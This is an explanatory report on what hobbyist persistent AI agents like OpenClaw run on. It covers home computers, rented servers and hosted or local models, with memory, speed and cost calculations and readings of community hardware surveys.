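# What hobbyist AI agents run on: home computers, rented servers and hosted models

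## The parts of a personal AI agent and the two choices its owner makes

A persistent personal agent is an AI agent that one person keeps running continuously, with memory, tools and a schedule. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers when someone opens it, a persistent agent stays connected to its owner's messaging apps day and night, reads and writes files, runs commands, and checks for work at set times. OpenAI, which runs such agents internally, calls them "persistent agents" and names OpenClaw as its example.

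OpenClaw is the best-known program of this kind. The developer Peter Steinberger created it as ClawdBot, and it collected 150,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, according to TechRadar's *Best hardware options for deploying OpenClaw*. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, now maintains it as free, open-source software. The Foundation doesn't sell or host anything, so each owner has to find a computer to run the program and a language model for it to call. No one keeps a register of these choices. According to OpenClaw's developers, a copy of the program contacts the Foundation only to check for a new version, which the owner can turn off, and sends its model requests directly to the model's provider. Anyone studying what hobbyist agents run on therefore has to infer it from partial evidence.

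The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a process that runs continuously and holds the connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal, Discord, iMessage and other chat apps. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists four more components. A runtime prepares each request to the model and handles the response. Tools give access to files, a web browser and the command line. Skills are instruction files for particular procedures, and stored sessions carry a conversation from one day to the next. OpenClaw does not include a language model.

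The memory and character an owner sees in an agent are stored in a folder of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* lists them: AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md the persona, USER.md a profile of the owner, and MEMORY.md long-term notes. The program copies their contents into the prompt at the start of each session, and the agent can edit them as it works. The owner chooses the model in a separate setting. If the owner changes it, the agent runs on a different model but keeps its name, notes and history.

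The heartbeat is a scheduled wake-up, every 30 minutes by default, at which the agent checks whether it has something to do. The gateway sends the model a checklist, and if nothing needs attention, the owner gets no message. Each wake-up uses tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill usage. OpenClaw's developers have since made the heartbeat one of the program's ordinary scheduled jobs, called "Proactive check", so that an owner can edit or delete it or give it its own model (OpenClaw, *Heartbeat migration*). *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test of six OpenClaw agents in early 2026, in which people started most of what the agents did, partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run.

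### One message, from the phone to the model and back

Suppose an owner on a train sends a WhatsApp message asking the agent to find the washing machine receipt and send it back. WhatsApp delivers the message to the gateway, which is linked to the owner's account as a device, much like a laptop browser. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains how to set this up. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the next steps. The gateway matches the message to a session and puts it in a queue, so that two requests in one conversation do not interfere with each other. The runtime assembles the context from OpenClaw's own instructions, descriptions of the available skills, the memory files and the conversation so far, then sends it to the model.

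The model returns text, which is either an answer or a request to use a tool, in this case to search a folder. The model cannot run the search itself, so the host, the computer on which the agent program runs, does it. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the host runs such commands by default without asking the owner first. The runtime adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns an answer without requesting another tool. The gateway then sends the reply to WhatsApp and stores the transcript in a database on the host.

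So one line sent from a phone can cause several calls to the model, each carrying far more text than the owner typed. The sequence is the same whether the model runs in a data centre or under the owner's desk. One of the few differences is the time limit, since by default OpenClaw stops waiting for a cloud model after 120 seconds without output and for a self-hosted one after 300.

### Host and model source

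The owner in that story chooses two computers separately, the host and the model source. The model source covers both where the model runs and who runs it. freeCodeCamp's *How to Deploy Your Own 24x7 AI Agent using OpenClaw* likewise puts choosing a model provider and choosing between a laptop, rented server and container in separate layers of the set-up.

The experiment by Shapira and colleagues shows that the choice of host is separate from the choice of model. They put each of their six agents on its own rented virtual machine at the hosting company Fly.io, with a 20-gigabyte disk. Two agents used Claude Opus, a closed model that only its developer Anthropic and licensed partners can run. The other four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither model could have fitted on those disks, so inference (the running of the model) happened elsewhere for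 all six agents.

An agent can run on three types of host. A home computer may be a Mac mini, an old desktop or a Raspberry Pi. A virtual private server, or VPS, is a small rented computer in a data centre that the owner administers. Managed hosting is a service that runs the agent program for the customer. The agent can use a closed model on a company's servers, an open-weight model on a company's servers, or a local model on hardware the owner controls. The three hosts and three model sources make nine combinations.

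| Host | Closed hosted model | Open-weight hosted model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home computer | Mac mini calling Claude | Spare laptop calling Kimi through a router | PC with a large graphics card, or a Mac with plenty of memory |
| VPS | Small rented server calling Claude | Small rented server calling Kimi | Unusual: a rented server with its own graphics processor, or one that calls a model at the owner's home |
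| Managed hosting | Paid service set to a closed model | Paid service set to an open-weight model | Close to empty |

The typical owner in the first cell wants the agent inside Apple's ecosystem. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenClaw Hosting* (2026) points out that an agent needs macOS to answer iMessages, which a rented Linux server cannot supply. This owner buys a Mac mini but still sends every request to Anthropic or OpenAI. The Mac mini is far more powerful than this work requires. The hosting guide *OpenClaw on a Mac mini* compares the purchase to buying an $800 machine for work that a €7.99 VPS can do, since with a hosted model the home computer only coordinates, keeps a connection open and stores a few files. The owner in the second cell is a tinkerer with a spare laptop who wants the same thing for less and picks a cheaper open-weight model.

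People who run a local model usually already have a strong graphics card or care a great deal about keeping their data at home. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* has them start a model server, then connect OpenClaw to it as a separate step. Memory is the obstacle, and for comfortable use OpenClaw's *Local models* recommends at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent set of graphics cards, at about $30,000.

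People who run an agent on a VPS are typically comfortable with Linux and want to keep the agent away from their personal files, which is also the reason Shapira and colleagues gave for renting machines. Managed hosting attracts people who want an agent without having to look after a server. Ampere, which sells managed hosting, offers plans from nothing to $79 a month, and its page *Mac Mini vs Hetzner* compares them with a $24 VPS that takes three to eight hours to set up. The page is a sales pitch, but managed hosting does let owners pay to save time.

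The two choices are separate but not statistically independent. Owners who use local models tend to host their agents at home, because a small VPS cannot run a capable model. Multiplying the share of agents hosted at home by the share that use local models is therefore not a valid way to estimate the share that do both. If 60 percent of agents ran in homes and 20 percent used local models, multiplying would give 12 percent, but the true figure could be close to 20 percent.

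### Paying for a hosted model

An owner can reach a hosted model in three ways. An API key is a credential that lets a program call the model, and the provider bills the owner for each token. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes requests to many companies' models through one account. The OpenClaw setting "openrouter/moonshotai/kimi-k2" names the router, the model's developer (Moonshot AI) and the model. A subscription login uses a flat-rate consumer account instead of an API key, which appeals to owners whose agents run continuously.

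For the same reason, providers have been wary of the subscription login. In early April 2026, Anthropic stopped Claude subscriptions from powering OpenClaw and similar tools, as Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported, though owners could still pay by usage. In May it announced separate monthly credits for such agents, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* described as a major reversal. On the day in June when the credits were due to start, Anthropic suspended the plan within about two hours, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). By contrast, OpenClaw's *OAuth* lists OpenAI's Codex login as explicitly supported for outside tools. Any count of agents using Claude or GPT depends on which of these rules applied at the time.

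### What "runs locally" can mean

Writers often call these agents local, which hides the distinction between host and model source. The front page of OpenClaw's documentation describes it as an assistant that "runs on your own hardware", but the setup further down the page requires an API key from a provider. Jin and colleagues call it "locally executable". Both descriptions are true of the program, but they don't specify where the model runs. When someone calls Claude from a Mac mini, the model runs in a data centre.

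OpenAlternative's directory page *ZeroClaw*, on a rival program, describes the difference more carefully, stating that nothing leaves the machine with a local model and "only your prompts" do with a hosted provider. In OpenClaw, though, the prompt includes the owner's profile, the agent's long-term notes and whatever the tools have just read. The two meanings of "local" also make local agents hard to count. A person who answers yes to "do you run your agent locally?" may mean the agent program or the model, and the sale of a Mac mini is evidence about the host but very little evidence about the model source.

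### The hobbyists and the rival programs

OpenClaw's developers aim the program at developers, "power users" and teams. In *Who is OpenClaw for?*, the software engineer U-Zyn Chua thinks most of the enthusiasm comes from people technical enough to install the program but not to manage it well. This is one engineer's impression, but it fits the set-up guides, which assume only some comfort with a command line. OpenClaw also has rivals. Hermes Agent, by the venture-funded company Nous Research, emphasizes memory and reusable skills more than OpenClaw does, and Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* describes the same pattern of SOUL.md and memory files. ZeroClaw is a single small program that runs on anything from a workstation to a Raspberry Pi and connects to more than 70 model providers, including local ones. nanobot is a compact version in Python. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*,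 tested seven such programs, all of which leave the choice of model open, so the grid applies to the rivals as well as to OpenClaw.

### Shares of what

A statement such as "a third of hobbyist agents use open-weight models" is unclear unless it specifies whether the share is of agents, owners, tokens or money. The number of agents can differ from the number of owners because one person can run several agents from a single gateway, and a team can share one agent. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network only for agents, had 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks, but this is a count of accounts, which may not match the number of people or of agents still running. Shares of tokens and money can differ too, since models have different prices and programs send different amounts of text.

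The measurements by Zheng and colleagues show how far apart the units can lie. They had OpenClaw attempt the same 350 programming tasks with several models. Take two of those runs and treat them as two owners, each with one agent, who set it the same work:

| Unit | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | Share of GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| New input tokens | 68.7 million | 34.6 million | 67% |
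| Output tokens | 8.1 million | 9.5 million | 46% |
| Cost | $338 | $87 | 80% |

One model's share of this two-agent example ranges from 46 to 80 percent depending on the measure, and every figure is correct. The exact ratios will not hold for a typical personal agent, because programming tasks are heavier than reminders and mail-sorting. Real owners also differ in how much they use their agents, which widens the gap between measures. Chua repeats hearsay about set-ups that cost $500 to $2,000 a day. At the lower figure, one owner would spend as much in a month as nearly 400 customers on Ampere's $39 plan. Data on tokens or spending mostly describe the heaviest users, while a count of agents gives idle ones equal weight.

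The number of agents in each cell is usually the most useful count for working out who could stop them. In April, Anthropic took flat-rate Claude access away from OpenClaw owners, but this didn't affect the machines their agents ran on or any agent with a local model. An owner whose agent calls an open-weight model can move to another company that serves the same model. A hosting company can shut down a VPS whatever model its agent calls.

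## Working out which models a given machine can run

An agent on a rented server with 4 GB of memory almost certainly uses a language model that runs elsewhere, and simple arithmetic is enough to show this. The same arithmetic can show that a larger machine could run a useful model, but its owner may still prefer a hosted one.

### Memory for the model and its context

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that its developer set during training. A computer that runs the model has to hold them in memory, and the space they take is:

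weights in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 35 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 35 × 4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 GB. At 16 bits, a common format for new releases, it would take 70 GB. Quantisation means storing the parameters in fewer bits, much like rounding. The loss in quality at 4 bits is modest. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the loss as one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark. The best laptop-sized model scored 47 on this index in May 2026.

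Real files are usually about a tenth larger than the formula gives, partly because quantised models keep some sensitive layers at higher precision. The same article lists the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 at 19 GB, compared with 17.5 GB from the formula, and the 27-billion version at 15 GB, compared with 13.5 GB.

The context needs memory too. For every token in it, each layer of the model computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that it will need again for every later token. The computer keeps them in a store called the KV cache, which grows in proportion to the length of the text:

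cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

Hob Forge's *Qwen3.5 4B Instruct GGUF* gives memory measurements for a model with 4 billion parameters. The model's cache took 256 MiB for a context of 8,192 tokens, or 32 KiB per token, which matches the formula for 8 layers, 1,024 numbers per key and 2 bytes per number. At 32,000 tokens the cache took 1 GiB, against 2.58 GiB for the weights. This is unusually little, because only eight of the model's layers keep a full cache. Hob Forge estimates that a conventional model of the same size needs about five times as much, which would be 5 GiB, nearly double the weights. Anyone who looks only at the download size can therefore badly underestimate how much memory an agent needs.

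### Bandwidth and mixture-of-experts models

A model that fits in memory can still be too slow. For each token of output, the processor has to read from memory every parameter that the token uses. The memory's bandwidth, the number of gigabytes it can deliver per second, therefore sets an upper limit:

output tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* gives the example of one with 70 billion parameters, which reads about 40 GB from memory per token. Apple's M4 Max laptop chip delivers 546 GB per second, which limits the model to about 14 tokens per second, and owners got 8 to 12.

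A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. The computer still has to store them all, but it reads far less. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. It takes up 63 GB, but the computer reads only about 2.7 GB per token, so the limit on the same laptop is about 200 tokens per second. The actual speed was 40 to 60 tokens per second. The formula is a fair guide for dense models, but other bottlenecks keep a mixture-of-experts model well below the limit.

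Mixture-of-experts models suit computers with a lot of fairly slow memory, such as Apple's desktops, while dense models suit graphics cards, whose memory is small and fast. The division isn't strict, though. *AI On Your Gaming PC* (Williams, 2026) describes Strata, a hobbyist project that runs a 125-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model on gaming hardware. The model has 24,576 small experts and needs ten for each token. At 4 bits it would take about 62 GB, more than any gaming card holds, so most of the experts have to be stored elsewhere in the computer. A gaming PC can therefore sometimes run a model that is too large for its graphics card's memory.

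### Why an agent is harder to serve than a chatbot

A question typed into a chatbot may be 50 tokens long, but an agent's prompt is far longer because the runtime adds text to it. The vendor Solvea repeats a community estimate of 17,000 tokens for OpenClaw's standing instructions alone. NVIDIA tells owners to give OpenClaw a context of at least 32,000 tokens, and 64,000 or more if they have the memory. In October 2026, the ready-made local set-ups in OpenClaw's documentation used a context of 64,000 tokens.

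Many owners will start well below that without knowing it. Ollama, a popular program for running local models, defaults to a context of 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of video memory, according to Remote OpenClaw. On a 16 GB card, that default is too small to hold even the agent's instructions.

The computer must also read the entire prompt before it starts to reply. Reading depends more on processing power than on bandwidth, and computers without a strong graphics processor are slow at it. In *Run OpenClaw Locally On AMD Ryzen™ AI Max+ Processors and Radeon™ GPUs*, a page by the chipmaker AMD, Pirzada (2026) reports that a Radeon card read 10,000 tokens in 4.4 seconds, so a 20,000-token prompt would take about 9. At 50 tokens per second, the same prompt would take 400 seconds, longer than OpenClaw's default limit of 300 for self-hosted models. To start answering within that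 limit, a machine needs to read about 67 tokens per second for a 20,000-token prompt and 107 for a 32,000-token one. Later requests are quicker if the model server can reuse the unchanged part of the prompt.

An agent's model also has to request tools in exactly the right format. OpenClaw treats anything that only resembles a request as text and doesn't run the tool. Its developers warn that a model that loads and answers a short prompt may still fail a full agent turn, and they advise owners to test it on real tasks.

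### Four machines

The table shows the results of these calculations for four common types of machine. The speeds are upper limits, calculated with the bandwidth formula for an M4 Mac mini (about 120 GB per second), an RTX 3090 graphics card (936 GB per second) and a computer with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ chip (256 GB per second).

| Machine | Model to test for fit | Weights | Memory left for everything else | Upper limit on output speed |
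|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB VPS | Qwen3.5 4B | 2.8 GB | 1.2 GB | Low, with no graphics processor |
| 16 GB Mac mini | Qwen 3.5 9B | about 5 GB | about 11 GB | 24 tokens per second |
| 24 GB graphics card | Qwen3.6 27B | 15 GB | 9 GB | 62 tokens per second |
| 128 GB unified memory | gpt-oss-120B | 63 GB | 65 GB | 95 tokens per second |

**A 4 GB VPS** can't fit a useful model. A 32,000-token context would take another gigabyte, leaving at most a few hundred megabytes for Linux and OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Llama Cpp plugin reference* recommends this same model, the smallest on its list, only for computers with at least 8 GiB. Smaller models exist, but the Mac rental company RentAMac found that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer fail at tool requests. The firmest conclusion about the model source that hardware alone supports is that an agent on such a server must be calling a model on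 another computer, nearly always a hosted one.

On a 16 GB Mac mini, the processor and graphics unit use the same memory, so a model shares the 16 GB with macOS and every open application. NVIDIA suggests Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B for graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB, and either should fit here. Qwen3.6 27B doesn't fit, because its 15 GB of weights would leave almost no memory for anything else. The owner can run a local model, but not one that most testers consider adequate for an agent. RentAMac calls even 14 billion parameters marginal.

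**24 GB graphics card.** A local agent becomes a realistic option at this size. Qwen3.6 27B leaves about 9 GB for the context, and NVIDIA's example loads it with 65,536 tokens. RentAMac recommends the same model. Haimaker, another vendor, names its successor, Qwen3.8 27B, whose weights need the same memory because it has the same number of parameters. Hardware Corner's *OpenClaw (local)* is more cautious, describing models of 20 to 35 billion parameters as the practical minimum for OpenClaw and their reliability as inconsistent.

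A machine with **128 GB of unified memory** can hold several large mixture-of-experts models, including gpt-oss-120B, Qwen 3.5 122B, which AMD promotes for its own chip, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. An independent developer compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB by storing most of the experts at about 2 bits per weight. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, output on recent Apple laptops slows by 30 to 50 percent once the context passes about 10,000 tokens, and the largest models become marginal beyond 64,000. OpenClaw's set-ups use a 64,000-token context.

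A computer's memory total should include only the memory that the model can use. The mini PC in number13's *Beelink SEi13 AI Review* (2026) has 32 GB of ordinary memory and 24 GB on a separate AI accelerator. The model runs on the accelerator, so the total is 24 GB, not 56 GB.

The same arithmetic can be used to infer where a model is running from its name. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is open-weight, but running it takes a server with eight data-centre graphics processors, according to Yotta Labs (2026), which sells access to hosted models. If a hobbyist reports using it, the agent is almost certainly calling a company's servers.

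### What the same hardware could run in 2024 and 2026

These answers go out of date quickly, because models have improved much faster than home computers. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight model that ran at 5 tokens per second or faster on Apple's top laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout:

| Date | Model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
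| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The article describes this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which makes the numbers look more exact than they are. A score of 20 on a benchmark doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The scores also come from the full-precision hosted versions, so the compressed copy on a laptop does somewhat worse. The dip in March 2025 is inconsistent with the article's rule, because the better Qwen model from the previous October was still available. These problems are too small to explain the overall rise. Most of the rise came in two jumps, the first when mixture-of-experts models reached laptops in 2025 and the second in April 2026.

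The second jump matters more for hobbyists because it didn't require an expensive laptop. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46, one point below DeepSeek V4 Flash, and fits on a 24 GB graphics card. In May 2024, the best model for a 128 GB laptop scored 10.

OpenClaw's documentation changed along with the models. The recommendation to spend about $30,000 on hardware for local models comes from its May 2026 guide. By July, according to the documentation, the installer offered a default local model for 8 GB machines, with the context capped at 8,192 tokens. By October, set-ups with 64,000-token contexts had replaced it, and the smallest was still for 8 GiB machines. Smaller caches like the one Hob Forge measured make this possible, since at 32 KiB per token a 64,000-token context takes about 2 GiB. The developers add that meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee that a model will fit or run quickly.

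Hardware has improved too, mainly in how much memory a given budget buys. *Local Hardware and Model Bounds Database* compares complete computers by price. Under $3,000, NVIDIA-based machines offer 24 GB of memory for models, Apple's offer 64 GB, and AMD's have reached 128 GB since 2025.

### What testers found on modest machines

Tom's Hardware reviewed the Beelink SER10 Max, a mini PC with 64 GB of memory that costs about $1,700 and ships with the OpenClaw agent and the Qwen 3.5 9B model already installed. The reviewer had the agent answering on Telegram after about ten minutes of set-up. The model produced 11.4 tokens per second, so a 1,350-token answer took around two minutes.

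The bandwidth formula explains most of this. The machine's memory delivers 89.6 GB per second and the model's weights take about 5 GB, so the limit is around 18 tokens per second. More memory wouldn't have helped, and a larger dense model would have been slower. The reviewer also found that the model sometimes gave false answers when OpenClaw had no suitable skill, and blamed the model's size rather than the PC. The reviewer advised buyers to give small tasks to the local model and the rest to a hosted one, and not to expect to "abandon your Claude subscription".

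Seoulhawk, who owns a Beelink SER10, reported something similar on the maker's forum. The local model worked well on its own, but with OpenClaw it became very slow and timed out. The next morning the setup seemed to work, and no one in the thread established why. One would expect these slowdowns and timeouts from a machine that processes long prompts slowly.

Testers with more memory did better, though not with every model. TweakTown's *OpenClaw* describes a trial on a 128 GB mini PC in the program's early months. With GLM 4.7 Flash, the agent couldn't act consistently, and the tester wasn't sure whether the settings, the quantisation or the model was to blame. With gpt-oss-120B, it followed instructions sent over WhatsApp to open a browser, go to the tester's website, and fill in and submit the contact form. The trial was short and had only one success, but the agent completed a real task.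 RentAMac also found that benchmarks can be misleading. A model that scored well looped endlessly on a simple series of tool requests, while a model half its size ran an agent for two weeks without a failure.

The hybrid setup that Tom's Hardware recommends was already in use on cheaper hardware. ArchBang's *GreenClaw* (2026) describes an agent on a second-hand Lenovo office desktop with 16 GB of memory and no graphics card. A small Qwen model handles quick answers and routes requests, and heavier work can go to Claude. In OpenClaw, an owner can combine the two kinds of model by naming a local one as the fallback for a hosted one, or the reverse. Such setups make it harder to estimate how many agents use local or hosted models, because the owner of an agent that uses both could truthfully give either answer in a poll.

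### The cost of an agent that never sleeps

Owners would have a strong reason to put up with slow local models if hosted ones were expensive enough. The heartbeat is a good test of the expense, because it costs money even when the owner asks for nothing. At the default interval of 30 minutes, the agent wakes 48 times a day. With 20,000 tokens of context each time, it uses 960,000 tokens a day, or 28.8 million in a 30-day month.

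Prices for hosted models vary widely. DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million input tokens for V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours and twice that at peak hours, according to DeepakNess's *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. The older V4 Flash costs $0.09 at Doubleword, a company that hosts open-weight models. For an expensive closed model, *Heartbeat Token Cost Analysis* assumes $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. These are round, illustrative figures, and readers can scale the results in proportion to current prices.

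Prompt caching can cut these bills. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the provider reuses its work and charges less for that part. Cached input for V4.1 Flash costs $0.003 per million tokens, and Doubleword charges $0.02. The table's figures for the closed model use an assumed 90 percent discount and leave out the extra fee that some providers charge for storing the text. The table is also based on the assumption that 18,000 of the 20,000 tokens are unchanged and that the model writes 800 tokens per wake-up, most of them reasoning that the owner never sees.

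| Hosted model | Input per month, no caching | Input per month, with caching | Output per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash at Doubleword | $2.59 | $0.78 | $0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $4.32 | $0.51 | $0.69 |
| Closed model at $3 and $15 | $86.40 | $16.42 | $17.28 |

Getting the prices in the caching column is harder than it looks. OpenClaw's caching guide explains that Anthropic keeps cached text for five minutes by default, so a heartbeat every 30 minutes misses the cache each time and is billed at the full price. To get the cached price, an owner has to choose the one-hour setting. *Saving 52% on Claude API Costs with Cache Optimization*, by an owner who examined 30 days of conversation data, describes a subtler mistake: the heartbeat was keeping the wrong cache alive. Fixing the caching cut the owner's Claude costs by about half.

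The amount of context matters as much as the price. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* estimates that a wake-up uses about 100,000 tokens if it carries the full conversation history, and only 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. On the closed model, without caching, heartbeats with the full history cost $432 a month, and those in fresh sessions cost $9 to $22. The bill also depends on how often the heartbeat runs. OpenClaw skips it when the checklist exists but is empty, and lengthens the default interval to an hour for owners who use an Anthropic login, but a wake-up that finds something to do may call the model several times. Published estimates need checking because they may assume the wrong interval. *Heartbeat Token Cost Analysis* assumes a wake-up every ten minutes, apparently because it mistakes a time limit in the program's code for the interval, so its daily costs are three times too high for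 the default setting.

Running an agent at home also uses electricity. ArchBang's desktop draws about 11 watts when idle, or 8 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs $1.60 at an assumed 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. A gaming PC with a 24 GB card uses much more. If it draws 60 watts when idle and another 300 while the model works, and each heartbeat keeps it busy for 30 seconds, staying switched on costs $8.64 a month and the heartbeats add 72 cents. The total of about $9.40 is nearly twice the uncached cost of V4.1 Flash, including output, and about a tenth of the closed model's. An owner who would leave the PC on anyway pays almost nothing extra, but someone who buys or switches on a computer to save money would spend less on a cheap hosted model.

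The owner in *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* (2026), a machine-learning researcher, ran OpenClaw on a Jetson, a small NVIDIA computer built for AI work, and still spent more than $400 on Claude in one week. The same article mentions people who lost $20 overnight to a misconfigured heartbeat, and a $10 monthly subscription to a cheaper model that covers a lot of use. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, an analyst who had come to depend on an OpenClaw assistant looked for an alternative to Claude among the computers already in the house, including a gaming PC with a 24 GB RTX 3090. By the calculations above, that card can run Qwen3.6 27B. The analyst instead moved the assistant to a hosted model, Kimi 2.5, through OpenRouter, which cut the cost to about a twentieth.

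## Reading community hardware surveys and forum polls

If memory limits which models a machine can run, a count of the machines people own should give an upper limit on how many of them could be running a local agent. The largest such count comes from the model-sharing site Hugging Face (2026), which in May ranked the 100 most common set-ups among 297,135 members who had filled in the hardware section of their profiles. In forum threads, enthusiasts also describe what they run on those machines. Both kinds of evidence come mostly from people who already like local models, and OpenClaw owners in general may be quite different.

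### What Hugging Face members own

The 100 set-ups account for 140,141 members, or 47 percent of those who answered:

| Type of machine | Members | Share of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate graphics card | 60,120 | 43% |
| System-on-chip | 50,077 | 36% |
| Processor only | 17,841 | 13% |
| Processor listed with a graphics card | 12,103 | 9% |

A system-on-chip combines a processor and a graphics unit that share memory. Apple makes 95.6 percent of those in the ranking, or 47,874 machines. The M4 generation is the most common (16,639), followed by the M1 (12,444), M3 (8,967), M2 (6,917) and the new M5 (2,907). The other 2,203 are computers with a lot of shared memory. Of these, 1,241 are DGX Sparks, NVIDIA's desktop machine for AI work, and 962 have AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip, also known as Strix Halo.

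Members with Apple machines make up 34 percent of those in the top 100 but 16 percent of all 297,135 members. The 16 percent is a minimum, since it leaves out any Apple machines outside the top 100. It is still probably the better estimate, because Apple has released only about 20 M-series chips and most are common enough to make the list. The 157,000 members outside the top 100 have hardware ranging from unusual graphics cards to rare pairings of card and processor.

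The 34 percent includes Macs other than the Mac mini. Members enter the name of the chip, and a MacBook Air and a Mac mini can have the same M4. Apple never sold a Mac mini with an M3-generation chip or an M1 Pro, so at least 13,782 of the Apple machines, or 29 percent, must be other models. The chip names don't show whether the rest are laptops or desktops.

The most common graphics card is NVIDIA's RTX 3060, with 4,737 members. Hugging Face attributes its lead to its 12 GB of memory, since the RTX 3060 Ti is faster but has only 8 GB, and it has about a quarter as many users. This is probably part of the reason, but the card is also very common among people who only play games. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX 4060 Laptop GPU is the most-used GPU* reports that the RTX 3060 came second, with 4.72 percent of users, in one month of Valve's survey of its gaming platform Steam. Many Hugging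 Face members may have bought the card for games and tried language models on it later.

### Who fills in the form

According to Hugging Face's *Hardware*, members who declare their machines get an estimate of which versions of a model will fit and a badge on their public profile showing their total computing power. Both are good reasons to answer for someone who wants to run models at home. An owner who calls Claude from a rented server has no use for either and can't declare the server as their own hardware. The survey therefore leaves out rented servers almost completely.

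Members also tend to list one machine even if they own several. A person with a gaming PC and an old laptop will probably list the PC, although the laptop is more likely to run an agent that has to stay on all night. New machines can be missing because the site's menu does not offer them yet. In *How to add GB10 into NVIDIA hardware list*, a post on the site's forum, the owner of a DGX Spark asks how to enter it. The Spark has since reached 36th place in the ranking, but owners who gave up before then may never have come back.

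Data from Hugging Face (2026) on the AI agents that call its site are rough evidence that this population overlaps little with the owners of personal agents. In June, OpenClaw accounted for 0.9 percent of the people whose agents used the site and Hermes Agent for 3.0 percent, compared with 25 percent for the coding tool Claude Code. These numbers don't measure popularity, because an agent with a hosted model rarely needs Hugging Face, the data cover only requests through one software library, and unidentified agents account for another 35 percent. Still, they give no reason to think that many of the 297,135 members run a personal agent.

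### How many of these machines could run a local agent

Tests of coding agents support a threshold of roughly 24 GB of memory for a realistic local agent. In *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka found that mixture-of-experts models with about 30 billion parameters could solve challenging problems at around 40 tokens per second on a Mac or a DGX Spark. The much smaller Gemma 4 E2B could not. The blogger ziyunli's notes on an online discussion of Qwen models similarly recommend a 27- or 35-billion-parameter model for a 24 GB card, and give the 35-billion one as the largest that a 32 GB machine can run.

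The published counts allow a rough sorting of the top 100 by this standard:

| Machine | Members | Memory for a model | Could it run such a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor only | 17,841 | Ordinary memory | Too slowly for an agent |
| Old GTX graphics cards | about 5,000 | 4 to 11 GB | No |
| RTX 3060 | 4,737 | 12 GB | Not entirely on the card |
| Apple M1, basic version | 4,499 | 16 GB at most | No |
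| Core i9 with RTX 4090 | 1,424 | 24 GB | Yes |
| Ryzen 9 with RTX 5090 | 1,504 | 32 GB | Yes |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 962 | 32 to 128 GB | Yes |
| DGX Spark | 1,241 | 128 GB | Yes |
| All others | about 102,900 | Varies | The published counts don't settle it |

About 5,100 machines, or 4 percent, pass the test, and about 32,000, or 23 percent, fail it. The rest can't be classified, so the share of capable machines in the top 100 could be anywhere from 4 to 77 percent. More than 43,000 of the rest are Apple machines, which are unclassified because Apple sells the same chip with very different amounts of memory. An M4 can have 16 GB or 32 GB, and an M3 Pro 18 GB or 36 GB.

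Two observations narrow this range a little. Only 22 percent of members with an M3-generation machine have the basic chip, and the others have a Pro, Max or Ultra, which usually comes with more memory, so the 4 percent is far too low. Verum Research's *What 265 Reddit Posts Reveal About the Local LLM Community* (2026) found that the main frustration on r/LocalLLaMA, Reddit's largest forum for local models, was the gap between cards with 12 to 16 GB and the 27-billion-parameter models that members wanted to run. If that complaint is common among enthusiasts, the 77 percent must be far too high.

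The threshold is also uncertain. AI Signal (2026) describes a May post by someone who ran the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 on a 12 GB card at 80 tokens per second, with a context of 128,000 tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, so the card doesn't have to hold all of it. If other owners can repeat this, the RTX 3060 row becomes a yes and the upper limit rises to 80 percent. AI Local's *The Hardware Stood Still* quotes another enthusiast who found a compressed Qwen 3.5 "shockingly capable" on 16 GB but didn't say at which tasks.

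Hugging Face says members enter the amount of memory and the number of units as well as the chip, so the site could get a much better count by adding up the memory directly and replacing the undecided row with a number.

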